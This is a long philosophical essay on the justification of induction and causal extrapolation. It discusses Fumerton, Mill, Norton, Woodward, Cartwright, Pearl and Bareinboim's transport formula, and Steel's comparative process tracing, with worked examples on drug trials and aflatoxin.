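In *Induction and Reasoning to the Best Explanation* (1980), Fumerton argued that Harman had the dependence backwards. Suppose someone finds footprints on a beach and reasons that a man probably walked there, because a man would have left such prints. They could also reason that a cow wearing shoes probably walked there, because it would have left such prints too. The two arguments have the same form and true premises, but we accept only the one about the man.

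According to Fumerton, we rely on an unstated premise, that men have produced the great majority of known footprints. With this premise, the inference is an ordinary enumeration: footprints have nearly always followed the presence of a man, here are some footprints, so a man was here. More elaborate cases add a deduction. If you know that Jimmy Carter is the only other person near the beach, and that you haven't walked there yourself, you can infer by enumeration that a man walked there and then deduce that it was Carter.

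He makes a similar argument about standards such as simplicity. If they are any good, the true theories that people have established without using them should turn out to be simple. In that case we can justify relying on simplicity by its past record. If those theories are not simple, we have no business relying on it. Sometimes we don't even need the record. When two theories *T*₁ and *T*₂ are equally probable, and new evidence forces the supporters of *T*₂ to add a further assumption *H*, the combination can't be more probable than *T*₂ was alone:

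$$P(T_2 \land H) = P(T_2)\,P(H \mid T_2) \le P(T_2).$$

This seems right about many everyday cases, and it identifies something missing from Harman's account. We find the cow implausible because of what we have seen cows do. In the urn example, people would base the 10% probability they assign to cheating on their experience of people with urns.

But Fumerton changes his premise partway through his argument. He begins with men *producing* footprints and ends with men being *present* just before the footprints appear. If gulls had also been present every time, his enumeration would also support the conclusion that a gull had been on the beach. That would be a good prediction, but, like a forecast from a barometer, it would not identify a cause.

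Goodman's riddle is a harder problem for Fumerton. Every footprint so far also fits the rule that men make footprints until 2030 and cows in shoes make them afterwards. To reject this rule, we seem to need a preference for simple hypotheses before we can count instances. Fumerton concedes in a footnote that it is somewhat plausible that establishing any theory, however modest, involves simplicity. If so, the past record of simple theories can't be the original justification for the preference, because nobody could have compiled the record without it.

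### Laws that stop tomorrow

In 1983 the philosophers David Armstrong and John Foster independently tried to strengthen the kind of explanation that Harman needed. If "all bodies fall" is only a summary of what happens, it can't explain past falls, because they are part of what it summarizes. Armstrong and Foster instead took a law of nature to be a kind of necessity that makes bodies fall. Such a necessity would make the long run of falling bodies unsurprising, whereas without it the run would be an enormous coincidence. So we should infer the law as the best explanation of the past falls, and can then deduce that bodies will fall tomorrow.

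Helen Beebee has objected that a law limited to the past would explain the data equally well. The hypothesis that bodies must fall at all times and the hypothesis that they must fall until midnight tonight, but are unconstrained afterwards, both make the past observations certain. These observations count heavily against coincidence, but they don't help us choose between the two laws because they leave the ratio of the laws' probabilities unchanged, as with Popper's two hypotheses about swans. The same difficulty arises with green and grue.

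Foster answered worries of this kind by arguing that a law with a time limit replaces one mystery with another, because we would want to know why that moment is special. Most people will agree. But this is a reason to think the time-limited law improbable from the start, and anyone who asks for a proof that no moment is special is asking Hume's question again.

Weintraub instead complains that these explanations are "pretty feeble" even if the law is permanent. If someone tells us it is a law that objects fall, we still don't understand why they fall. Newton's laws are a better explanation because they connect falling objects with the tides and the planets. They also yield predictions that the bare law doesn't, such as that gravity is about 11% weaker 400 kilometres above the ground.

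### Mill and the regress

The strongest argument for putting enumeration first is a regress. If someone asks the engineer why she expects cold steel to crack, she can describe what happens at the tip of a flaw. If they ask why the next piece of steel should behave like the pieces in the laboratory, she can describe how iron atoms are arranged and how cold makes it harder for them to slip past one another. She can answer further questions with more physics, but eventually she will reach a regularity that nobody can explain, such as the value of the electron's charge, which physicists accept by enumeration alone. Her explanation then rests on the inference Bacon called childish, and it seems it can't be more secure than that inference.

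Mill accepted a version of this about his own methods. An investigator who uses his method of difference has to assume that the effect has a cause. The method therefore depends on the law of universal causation, that every event follows from some earlier conditions according to a fixed rule. In *Of the Evidence of the Law of Universal Causation*, a later chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill argues that simple enumeration supports this law.

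Mill thought the law of causation could rest on simple enumeration because the danger of enumeration is "in an inverse ratio to the largeness of the generalization". A rule about swans can hold throughout Europe and fail in Australia because it depends on a local arrangement of causes. But the law of causation applies to every event, so it could have been refuted at any time and place. If it has never failed, its truth can't depend on local conditions, and anything that could interfere with it must be so rare that nobody has ever met it. This broad enumeration can then support the methods people use to check narrower ones.

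Radioactivity is a hard test of this answer. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing determines the moment at which a particular unstable atom decays, though some physicists prefer interpretations in which something does. If the standard view is right, exceptions to Mill's law have always been common and close by. Several thousand atoms decay every second in each human body, but nobody in Mill's time had noticed. Mill said that a lack of known exceptions is good evidence only if we would have heard of any that existed. Even experience from every time and place doesn't meet this condition if the exceptions are too small to see.

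In Mill's day, nobody could give the causes of most fevers or changes in the weather. Mill sensibly treated these as events whose causes had not yet been found, but a strict enumerator should at least not have counted them as successes. If Weintraub is right about flames, we need some explanation of why we failed to find a cause before we can dismiss such cases, so the enumeration that was supposed to support all our explanations was never simple enumeration.

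Mill also thought it would be folly to assume that the law of causation holds in distant parts of the universe, where conditions may be quite unlike ours, and he extended it only to adjacent cases. Broad experience strengthens an enumeration within the range of conditions people have experienced.

Mill's answer fails as a proof of universal causation, but it weakens the regress argument. Even if the engineer's knowledge rests on enumeration, it may be stronger than the toll-keeper's, because her enumerations cover far more varied conditions. Physicists have measured the electron's charge with different instruments, in different materials and at very different temperatures, whereas the toll-keeper has watched one bridge in mild weather. The engineer and the toll-keeper both rely on past cases, but their predictions about frost need not be equally good.

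A causal prediction can still be weaker than a direct count, because it may depend on several regularities. If the engineer needs four independent assumptions and is 98% sure of each, she can be only about 92% sure that all of them hold. For an ordinary lorry on an ordinary day, the toll-keeper's count of 10,000 crossings may well be the better evidence.

### Curie's crystals

Norton responds to these disputes by giving up the search for a general rule. In his *material theory of induction*, every warranted inductive inference gets its warrant from some fact about the subject matter, and no form of argument works everywhere. We can infer that all men are mortal from the fact that some are, but we can't infer that all men are Greek from the fact that some are. The two inferences have the same form, but according to Norton only the first is warranted, because members of a species generally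 share their basic biology but not their nationality.

His main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. Several tons of uranium ore residue yielded only a few tenths of a gram of radium, and separating it from barium took several thousand crystallisations. Yet her doctoral thesis of 1903 stated plainly that crystals of radium chloride have the same form as those of barium chloride. Ernest Rutherford repeated this in 1913 as a general fact. Both were generalising from very small amounts to every possible sample of radium chloride.

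Counting can't explain their confidence. All the first specks had also come from Curie's laboratory and were in Paris, yet nobody concluded that radium chloride exists only in Paris. Colour would also have been a bad property to extrapolate. Curie noticed that barium chloride crystals containing some radium turned yellow, orange or pink, while those of pure radium chloride stayed colourless.

Norton argues that what chemists had learned over the previous century justified the inference. René Just Haüy had proposed that every crystalline substance is built from tiny units of one characteristic shape. Crystals fall into a few geometrical systems, and those of a single substance nearly always belong to the same system, even when they look very different. One good sample is therefore enough. The conclusion is very probable but not certain, because some substances can crystallise in more than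 one system. Calcium carbonate, for example, forms both calcite and aragonite.

This is a better answer than Mill's own to his question of why one instance is sometimes enough and thousands sometimes prove little. It also fits the urn and bridge cases, where the strength of the conclusion depended on facts outside the count. Hitchcock (1997) similarly argues that even when every examined member of a class has a property, our background knowledge may make the next one unlikely to have it.

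The crystal example also suggests that Harman's requirement is too strong. Chemists could rely on the principle without a good explanation of why it held. Haüy's picture of stacked building blocks was crude, and in 1903 nobody could see how atoms are arranged inside a crystal. So a warranted enumeration needs some reason to think the unobserved cases are like the observed ones in the relevant respect. A causal explanation is one such reason, but a well-tested fact about which properties stay constant can be enough.

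The main objection to the material theory is that the regress returns. Chemists learned Haüy's principle by induction from many crystals. According to the theory, some further fact must have warranted that induction, and another fact must have warranted that one. If the chain ends, people accept its last fact without inductive support. If it goes on forever or loops back on itself, it is hard to see where the support comes from.

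Norton's later chapter *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's problem as a difficulty for logics based on universal rules. Someone who relies on one universal rule has to use that rule to defend it. Norton relies on no such rule. He compares the facts that warrant our inferences to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up although none could stay in place alone.

A set of facts that support one another in this way is stable, but a critic can build another set from grue-like facts. In that set, chromium makes stones green through 2030 and blue afterward, and everything else we believe about light and minerals has a matching clause. Those facts would support one another too. Norton can correctly reply that we have no evidence for the extra clauses, but we will also have no direct evidence against them until 2031.

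This leaves Hume's problem largely unsolved, but the material theory is still useful to people choosing between predictions. It requires anyone who extends a count to name the fact that makes the new case like the old ones, so that others can check it. A toll-keeper who expects an ordinary lorry to cross safely tomorrow can say that sound steel hardly changes overnight in mild weather. To justify sending a lorry over in frost, he would have to say that cold makes no difference to steel, which anyone could disprove by chilling a notched steel bar and striking it with a hammer.

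## How causal knowledge supports predictions under new conditions

A toll-keeper who predicts from his record of safe crossings that a new lorry will cross safely needs some fact that makes the new crossing like the old ones. A causal explanation provides such facts because it specifies the conditions that a regularity depends on. His 10,000 crossings had many things in common besides mild weather. For example, the bridge was always green, and perhaps no driver was over seven feet tall. Since these things never varied, the toll-keeper can't learn from his record whether any of them mattered.

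Causal knowledge supports some extrapolations to new conditions and gives reason to doubt others. Whether a girder cracks depends only on the load, the flaws in the steel and the steel's toughness, so the engineer can tell which new conditions matter. Frost lowers the toughness, so she worries about it. Red paint changes none of the three, so she can extend the record of past crossings to a red bridge even if no lorry has ever crossed one.

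### Invariance under intervention

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), the philosopher James Woodward bases his account of explanation on *invariance*. A relationship is invariant if it would still hold when other things change, and the range of changes over which it would hold is its *domain of invariance*.

Almost any generalization survives some changes. Woodward's example is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been elsewhere or China had had a different leader. But putting a penny into the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. Woodward therefore requires a causal relationship to survive at least some *interventions* on the supposed cause.

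An intervention on *X* is an idealised experiment to find out whether *X* affects *Y*. It changes *X*, affects *Y* only through *X*, if at all, and is not correlated with the other causes of *Y*. A doctor who gives a new drug to her healthier patients breaks the last condition. If patients recover partly because they know they are getting the drug, she also breaks the second, because she has affected their recovery other than through the drug itself. The child who pushed the barometer's needle down on random days was intervening on the reading. Natural events can also count as interventions if they meet these conditions.

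This definition uses causal ideas, since nobody can tell whether a change counts as an intervention without knowing something about the other causes of *Y*. Woodward admits this but denies that the definition is viciously circular, because the investigator doesn't have to know in advance whether *X* causes *Y*. People do still need some causal knowledge to gain more.

Woodward holds that an explanation must help answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He borrows the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of men who regularly take birth control pills. None of them gets pregnant, and anyone who predicts that the next one won't either will be right. But the pills don't affect whether the men get pregnant, so this record is no guide to what would happen if the men stopped taking them or if women started.

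### Degrees of invariance

A relationship can hold under some interventions and fail under others. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road. The driver could establish very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, and could use this to drive at a chosen speed. But the relationship would change on a hill, in a headwind, with different fuel, or after somebody cleaned the spark plugs, whereas the laws of thermodynamics would hold in all these cases.

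Woodward thinks that the throttle relationship explains the car's speed as long as conditions stay within its domain, but that the explanation is shallow. The engineering principles behind it are more invariant, in the sense that practically any change that disrupts them will also disrupt the throttle relationship. Many other changes disrupt only the throttle relationship.

His other example compares two laws about gases. For one mole of gas at pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T*, with *R* a constant, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals law are

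$$PV = RT \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(P + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = RT.$$

In the van der Waals law, the constant *a* reflects the attraction between the molecules and *b* reflects their size. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, this law and the ideal gas law give pressures within half a per cent of each other. In a one-litre container, the ideal gas law predicts 24.6 atmospheres and the van der Waals law predicts 22.1, which is closer to the actual pressure. Someone who had tested only large containers could have collected thousands of measurements without noticing a difference. Knowing that molecules take up space and attract one another would have given them a reason to distrust the ideal gas law in a small container.

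Two relationships can be ranked this way only if the domain of one contains the domain of the other, which is often not the case. Woodward says that scientists in each field then give more weight to certain kinds of change. For instance, physicists expect fundamental laws to hold at every place and time. He traces these expectations to what scientists have found to be invariant in the past, so they rest partly on enumeration. Such expectations can fail, as physicists learned in the 1950s when they discovered that the weak force is not symmetric between left and right.

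### Capacities and arrangements

Nancy Cartwright (1999) argues in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* that regularities come from something more basic, the *capacities* of things, which are their powers to contribute to an effect. A regularity appears only where parts with stable enough capacities are arranged in a fixed enough way, in a stable enough environment. She calls such an arrangement a *nomological machine*, meaning one that produces laws.

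Cartwright's example from nature is the solar system. Mars follows an ellipse because the sun attracts it and nothing else disturbs it much. She calls this freedom from interference *shielding*. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the theory of gravity and looked for something disturbing the planet, which led them to Neptune.

The same capacity can have opposite results in different arrangements. Two electrons repel each other, which tends to move them apart. But in an apparatus Cartwright describes, the repulsion pushes one electron out of a cylinder and into a magnetic field, which carries it into a chamber closer to the other electron than where it started. Similarly, a tax on a product usually raises its price, but in a simple model of a two-product economy it can lower the price, depending on how supply and demand for the two products are connected.

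Woodward and Cartwright agree that people can explain and predict without universal laws, but they differ about what carries over from old cases to new ones. Woodward thinks a relationship between variables carries over if the new case lies within its domain of invariance. Cartwright thinks the contribution of each part carries over, while the relationship between the variables may be quite different when the parts are rearranged. Woodward's examples of invariant relationships include Newton's law of gravity, which relates force to masses and distance. Cartwright objects to treating this law as a regularity, because nobody can deduce any motion from it without knowing how the bodies are arranged and what else is acting on them.

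Cold makes girders harder to bend but easier to crack, so there is no single relationship between temperature and the load a girder can bear. An engineer who knows both effects and the size of the girder's flaws can work out which effect limits the load. Woodward could describe her as using an invariant relationship among temperature, flaw size and load, but her calculation would be the same.

Cartwright's account is more helpful when causes act together in a way nobody has tried, because it emphasizes that prediction then requires a rule for combining them. Physicists can add forces as vectors, but doctors have no equally general rule for predicting what two drugs will do together.

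### Causal diagrams

A *causal diagram* records assumptions about what affects what, with a letter for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In a diagram of the barometer, arrows run from air pressure to the reading and from air pressure to storms, but no arrow connects the reading with storms. Leaving out that arrow means assuming that changing the reading would not directly affect the weather.

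The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation *do*(*x*) for an intervention that sets a variable *X* to the value *x*. In a diagram, this removes every arrow into *X* and leaves everything else as it was. With this notation, we can distinguish the chance of a storm after an ordinary low reading from the chance after a child pushes the needle down:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) = 0.8, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = 0.125.$$

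Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use causal diagrams to decide when the results of an experiment in one population apply to another. They complain that researchers like to list threats to generalization, which makes them look prudent, but rarely state the assumptions that would justify generalizing.

To compare two populations, an analyst can draw a *selection diagram*, which adds a marker *S* to the causal diagram with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Leaving out an arrow from *S* to a variable means assuming that the variable responds to its causes in the same way in both populations. If *S* points to every variable, an experiment in one population does not help predict what will happen in the other.

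### The transport formula

Suppose researchers have run a randomised trial of a treatment, and doctors want to know how well it would work in a target population with a different mix of ages. If the populations differ only in age, they can use the *transport formula*:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here *x* indicates whether people receive the treatment, *y* is the outcome (recovery), and *z* is an age group. *P* stands for probabilities in the study population and *P*\* for probabilities in the target population. *P*(*y* | *do*(*x*), *z*) is the proportion of age group *z* who recover in the study when the researchers assign them *x*, and *P*\*(*z*) is the share of the target population in that age group. The doctors multiply these two numbers for each age group and add the results (Σ). The left-hand side is the proportion of the target population who would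 recover if everyone there received *x*.

Say the treatment raises recovery by 30 percentage points in the young and 5 in the old:

| Age group | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Effect | Share of study | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 80% | 20% |
| Old | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 20% | 80% |

In the study, 73% of treated patients and 48% of untreated ones recover, a difference of 25 points. For the target, the formula gives

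$$\begin{aligned}
\text{treated:}\quad & 0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 45\% = 52\%,\\
\text{untreated:}\quad & 0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 42\%.
\end{aligned}$$

The treatment should therefore raise recovery in the target by only 10 points. Someone who extended the overall result by simple enumeration would predict 25 points, and a trial a hundred times larger would have made them more confident in that prediction without correcting the error.

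The assumption behind the formula is easiest to see from how one derives it. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(x)).$$

Treating people doesn't change their age, so the last term is just *P*\*(*z*). The remaining step is to replace the target's recovery rates with those from the study, which requires that for every age group

$$P^*(y \mid do(x), z) = P(y \mid do(x), z).$$

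For people of the same age, the chance of recovery with the treatment must be the same in both populations, and so must the chance of recovery without it. In the selection diagram, *S* may affect recovery only through age.

The populations may still differ in who would choose to take the treatment. This difference, represented by an arrow from *S* to treatment, is harmless because *do*(*x*) describes what happens when people receive *x* regardless of what they would have chosen. Outside a trial, such choices can cause confounding, so the recovery rates in the formula come from an experiment.

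### When the pathway is blocked

Suppose the treatment works only after a liver enzyme converts it into an active form, much as the body converts codeine into morphine. In a second target population, also 20% young, everyone takes another medicine that blocks this enzyme, so the treatment has no effect on anyone there.

The transport formula still gives 10 points, because the only information it uses about the target is people's ages. Reweighting the study's results by age could not give the right answer of zero, since any weighted average of 30 and 5 lies between 5 and 30.

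Doctors would miss the problem if they checked the formula's prediction for untreated patients against the target's medical records before introducing the treatment. The formula predicts that 42% will recover, and 42% do. The figures match because a blocked enzyme makes no difference to people who haven't taken the treatment.

Doctors who know about the enzyme can make a better prediction. They add a variable *M* to the diagram for the amount of the active form in the blood, with arrows from treatment to *M* and from *M* to recovery. They also draw an arrow from *S* to *M*, since something in the target may interfere with the conversion. They can then measure *M* by treating a few people in the target and testing their blood. If the tests find none of the active form, and the treatment works only through *M*, these people should recover at the same rate as untreated people of their age, so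 the predicted effect is zero. The blood tests would be much quicker and cheaper than another trial.

Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for a related case, in which a drug affects a disease partly through a biological marker and the populations differ only in how the marker responds to the drug. Leaving age aside and writing *m* for the level of the marker, it is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(y \mid do(x), m)\,P^*(m \mid x).$$

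The weights now come from the marker levels of people in the target population who take the drug. This works only if nothing confounds the relationship between the drug and the marker.

### Why the populations differ

In another of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result to New York. They have recorded people's language skills but not their ages. Language skill does not affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is associated with age, which does. The researchers find that the two cities differ in language skill.

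The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers simply acquire the language skill younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, but it may not if New Yorkers are older. The researchers can't determine which is true from their records of treatment, skill and outcome, however many people the records cover. They need to know why language skill differs between the cities, because reweighting by skill just because it differs could make a correct prediction worse.

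Analysts can at least use diagrams to determine what follows from a given set of assumptions. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a transport formula whenever the diagram permits one. If it finds none, the analyst has to add assumptions or run another experiment.

### Limits of the formula

The prediction depends on a correct diagram. An analyst who doesn't know about the enzyme will leave it out and get 10 points from a valid calculation. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing where two populations differ is more demanding than knowing the causal structure of either one. To justify leaving out an arrow from *S* to recovery, doctors may seem to need the knowledge of the target that they hoped to get from the study. This difficulty is known as the extrapolator's circle.

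Every group in the target also has to appear in the study. Suppose that a third target is 20% young, 50% old and 30% very old, and that the trial included nobody very old. The first two groups contribute 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 points to the average effect. If nothing is known about the very old, the treatment's effect on them could lie anywhere between −100 points (everyone would recover without it and nobody with it) and +100 points (the reverse), so the average effect could lie anywhere between −21.5 and 38.5 points. Recruiting more young and old patients would not narrow this range.

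*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that tests a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs, for two weeks. During the test, people use it mostly for routine debugging, but after its release they start using it to move whole programs to new systems. The company can reweight its results to allow for a different mix of the tasks it tested, but it can't recover the agent's effect on a task that never came up in the test.

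Unknown differences remain even if the study includes every age group. Perhaps people in the target population store the treatment in hot cupboards, which spoils it. The more carefully doctors have looked for such differences, the more reasonable it is to leave them out of the diagram, but the formula does not measure how carefully they looked. The formula also does not cover every kind of prediction. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, notes that these methods establish strong results about causal effects, but that people extrapolate other things too. A hospital that expects the treatment to save money needs further evidence about costs.

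In other cases, the transport formula doesn't apply even though causal knowledge supports a prediction. Suppose that a contaminated drug kills one in ten of the patients who would otherwise have survived, whatever else is wrong with them. In the study, 2% of patients would have died anyway, so the drug raises deaths to 11.8%. In the target population, 40% would have died anyway, for reasons nobody understands. The analyst must therefore draw an arrow from *S* to death, which rules out the formula. But anyone who knows how the contamination works can multiply the 60% survival rate by 0.9 to get 54%, and predict that 46% will die.

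The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt and his colleagues have argued that selection diagrams may be unhelpful, citing cases in which a standard diagram leaves out useful knowledge about the form of a causal relationship, such as that a drug kills a fixed fraction of the people who would otherwise survive. Pearl (2019), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, disagrees because an analyst can keep the diagram and add this knowledge.

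### Is the necessary knowledge available?

Cartwright's work suggests a more basic objection, that people rarely know enough to draw the diagram. She thinks nomological machines are rare and much of what happens in nature is not regular at all. Even in physics, she says, scientists have found concepts and rules that work together precisely in only a few theories, and with great effort. In economics, the tests are less direct and the results much less clear. If she is right, an economist who wants to apply the results of a trial in one country to another will seldom know which mechanisms the two countries share.

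Pearl and Bareinboim respond to this kind of worry by arguing that investigators still need the analysis to find out what knowledge the task requires and how much the conclusion depends on what nobody knows. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) notes that investigators can use a transport formula to determine which information to take from each study and how to combine it. In the enzyme example, one doctor predicts an effect of 10 points and the other predicts zero. They can trace their disagreement to a single arrow in the causal diagram and settle it with a blood test.

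Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton have urged researchers to combine trials with theory and other kinds of evidence. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomes their advice but complains that they provide no language for stating what researchers already know and working out what follows from it. He quotes Cartwright's 1989 slogan, "No causes in, no causes out", to support his view that statistics alone can't do this. The statistician Andrew Gelman responded that researchers need both causal and statistical thinking, and that causal reasoning does not remove ordinary problems of sampling and measurement.

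Pearl's reply is a good answer to people who extrapolate without stating their assumptions, since they rely on the same missing arrows whether or not they draw a diagram. But it doesn't make the causal knowledge any easier to get. An honest economist may have to draw arrows from *S* to nearly every variable, and the algorithm will then usually find no formula. She will learn that she can't yet justify applying the foreign trial's result at home, and which mechanisms she would have to study first.

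## Extrapolating to cases that cannot be tested directly

Doctors who doubt that a medicine will work in a new population can treat a few people there and test their blood. Toxicologists can't do the same with a suspected poison, because they aren't allowed to feed it to people for years to see whether they get cancer. They give it to rats instead, and then have to judge from the rats' tumours whether it could cause cancer in humans.

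*Across the Boundaries* (2008), by the philosopher Daniel Steel, is about this problem. Researchers have found a causal relationship in a *model*, the animals or people they can study, and want to know whether it also holds in a target they can't experiment on. The target almost certainly differs from the model in ways that could matter.

### Extrapolating by default

The simplest policy is to assume that the relationship carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains Steel's objection that this policy lets people extrapolate more freely the less they know.

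Suppose two toxicologists read the same report of tumours in rats. One knows nothing about how the body breaks the chemical down, while the other knows that human livers break it down by a different route than rat livers do, and suspects that this matters. The default policy lets the first toxicologist conclude that the chemical causes cancer in humans but does not let the second, even though the first has no better evidence. It also gives the second no guidance about what to conclude instead.

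Mill's condition on exceptions suggests a repair. Just as a lack of known exceptions counts as evidence only if we would have heard of any, a lack of known differences between rats and humans should count only if somebody has looked where such differences would appear. But deciding where to look requires some causal knowledge.

Another defence of the default is its track record. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames 1992) reports that about 75% of chemicals that cause cancer in one rodent species also cause it in a second. This count is useful, but it comes from rats, mice and hamsters, which are closely related and which laboratories test under similar conditions. Humans live much longer than rodents and usually meet far smaller doses. Nobody can compile the same record for humans without running unethical experiments.

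The default is easier to defend for predictions of harm. A regulator who bans a food dye because it gives rats cancer loses little if the dye turns out to be safe for people. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson 2019) distinguishes acting on a causal claim as a precaution from establishing it, and the regulator needs only grounds for precaution. Someone who gives people a drug because it did not hurt monkeys can't use this defence, since people may be hurt if the prediction is wrong.

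### The extrapolator's circle

To improve on the default, researchers have to show that the model resembles the target in the respects that matter. Steel calls the difficulty of doing this the *extrapolator's circle*. Critics of animal experiments have turned it into an argument that such experiments are useless:

1. Researchers may extrapolate a causal relationship from a model only if they know that the target resembles it in the causally relevant respects.
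2. To know this, they must know how the cause works in the target.
3. If they know how the cause works in the target, they already know whether it produces the effect there.
4. So extrapolation is always either unjustified or unnecessary.

Steel rejects the second premise because he thinks partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In his method, *comparative process tracing*, researchers first work out the mechanism in the model stage by stage. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. Biologists can often guess which stages these are from what they know of related species. For example, animals differ widely in how they metabolise chemicals, but they all use the same four DNA bases.

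Sometimes one comparison can do the work of several. Suppose that in the model a cause *X* produces an effect *Y* through three intermediate stages:

$$X \to A \to B \to D \to Y.$$

If researchers find that *X* changes *D* in the target as it does in the model, they needn't examine *A* and *B*, because either those stages are similar or their differences don't stop *X* from affecting *D*. They must still assume that *D* leads to *Y* in the target as it does in the model, so *D* should be as close to *Y* as possible.

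In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) stress that this shortcut works only if *X* has no route to *Y* that bypasses *D*, and any important difference at *A* or *B* produces a difference at *D*. They think researchers seldom know enough to confirm either condition.

Steel's conclusion is also modest. He proves a theorem about when a cause that raises the risk of an effect in the model also raises it in the target, but the theorem does not give the size of the effect. According to Russo (2009) in *Comparative process tracing*, the theorem requires that the mechanisms in the model do not have opposing effects and that at least some members of the target have the mechanism intact.

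Exercise shows why opposing mechanisms are a problem. Soldiers on fixed rations lose weight when they exercise more, because they burn more calories. People who choose their own meals also burn more calories, but the exercise makes them hungrier. If a run burns 300 calories and the runner then eats 350 more than usual, the calorie-burning mechanism works as it does in the soldiers, but the runner gains weight.

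### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Moulds that grow on peanuts and maize produce poisons called aflatoxins. Experimenters found that aflatoxin B1, the most common of them, causes liver cancer in rats, but did not find this effect in mice. Liver cancer was more common among people exposed to it than among others. But *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) points out that many of the exposed people also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the same disease. Toxicologists wanted to know whether humans respond to aflatoxin B1 more like rats or like mice.

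In mice, rats and humans, liver enzymes first convert the toxin into a more reactive substance. Mice do this fastest, so someone who compared only this stage might expect them to be in the most danger. Other enzymes then neutralise the reactive substance, and mice are much better at this than rats or humans.

The researchers followed the process further in rats. The substance that the liver fails to neutralise binds to guanine, one of the bases in DNA. In cells with this damage, an adenine–thymine pair replaces a guanine–cytosine pair unusually often. The researchers also found this mutation in tumour-driving genes in rats that had received aflatoxin, but not in rats that hadn't. They couldn't deliberately expose people to aflatoxin to look for the mutation, but human cells in laboratory dishes developed it too.

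Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide than the mouse to aflatoxin's effects on humans. Once researchers know that mice are protected by an enzyme that works much less well in people, healthy mice are no evidence that aflatoxin is safe for people to eat, however many mice are tested.

The comparison may even help estimate the size of the risk. Human cells had more damaged DNA than rats did, so Trott suggests that the effect in rats could be a lower limit for the effect in humans. He cautions that this compares cells in dishes with cells in living animals. The inference also assumes that humans are no better than rats at repairing the damage.

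### Are the rats redundant?

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel has not escaped the extrapolator's circle. Steel cites studies of human cells and tissue to show that humans metabolise aflatoxin as rats do. They argue that these human studies make the rat studies unnecessary.

The critics also complain that the human evidence came from laboratory samples and included no clinical outcomes. This is true, but it undermines their first complaint. Nobody had watched the human cells turn into tumours. The cells showed that aflatoxin damages human DNA in a particular way, but the evidence that an animal with this damage gets cancer came from the rats.

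A simple calculation shows how both can be necessary. Suppose that aflatoxin causes cancer in humans only if it damages DNA in the human liver and this damage leads to tumours. Before any study, say a toxicologist gives each step a probability of 30% and treats them as independent. Human cell studies raise the first to 95%, and rat studies raise the second to 90%. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cells only:}\quad & 0.95 \times 0.30 \approx 29\%,\\
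\text{rats only:}\quad & 0.30 \times 0.90 = 27\%,\\
\text{both:}\quad & 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 86\%.
\end{aligned}$$

Neither set of studies is much use without the other. The third premise of the circle is therefore true only of someone who knows every step in the target, and the toxicologist doesn't. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, makes this a general requirement that evidence about the target be feasible to get and not make the result from the model redundant.

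### Policies that nobody has tried

Khosrowi thinks comparative process tracing worked for aflatoxin partly because people had already eaten it. Researchers could observe liver cancer and wanted to know whether aflatoxin, hepatitis B or both caused it. Observational studies helped because the association between aflatoxin and liver cancer remained when researchers allowed for hepatitis B. Governments, by contrast, usually want to predict the effect of a policy in a place where nobody has tried it.

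His example is free bed nets treated with insecticide. Suppose a trial in one region finds that they reduce malaria. They work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. An economist who wants to know what will happen in a second region, where nobody owns a net, can't find out from its statistics. However detailed they are, they can't show how anything varies with net ownership. Handing out nets there would answer the question, but that would be testing the policy directly.

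Even if the same steps exist in both regions, they may differ in strength. Say a school programme raises test scores by

$$b + gW$$

points, where *W* is the number of hours of extra tuition that pupils receive, *b* is the effect without any tuition, and *g* is what each hour adds. In the study, *b* is 5 and *g* is 1, so pupils with two hours gain 7 points. In the target, classmates mock pupils who need tuition, and *g* is −1. Those pupils gain only 3 points. The transport formula can correct for a different number of hours, but an economist who uses it with the study's results will assume that extra hours help.

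Khosrowi's remedy is to use kinds of evidence that economists tend to avoid. Researchers could catch local mosquitoes and test the insecticide on them, or ask people what they would do with a free net. The answers may be unreliable, since people who want a net have a reason to promise to sleep under it. But this evidence avoids the circle, because researchers could not learn from interviews alone how much malaria the nets prevent and would still need the original trial.

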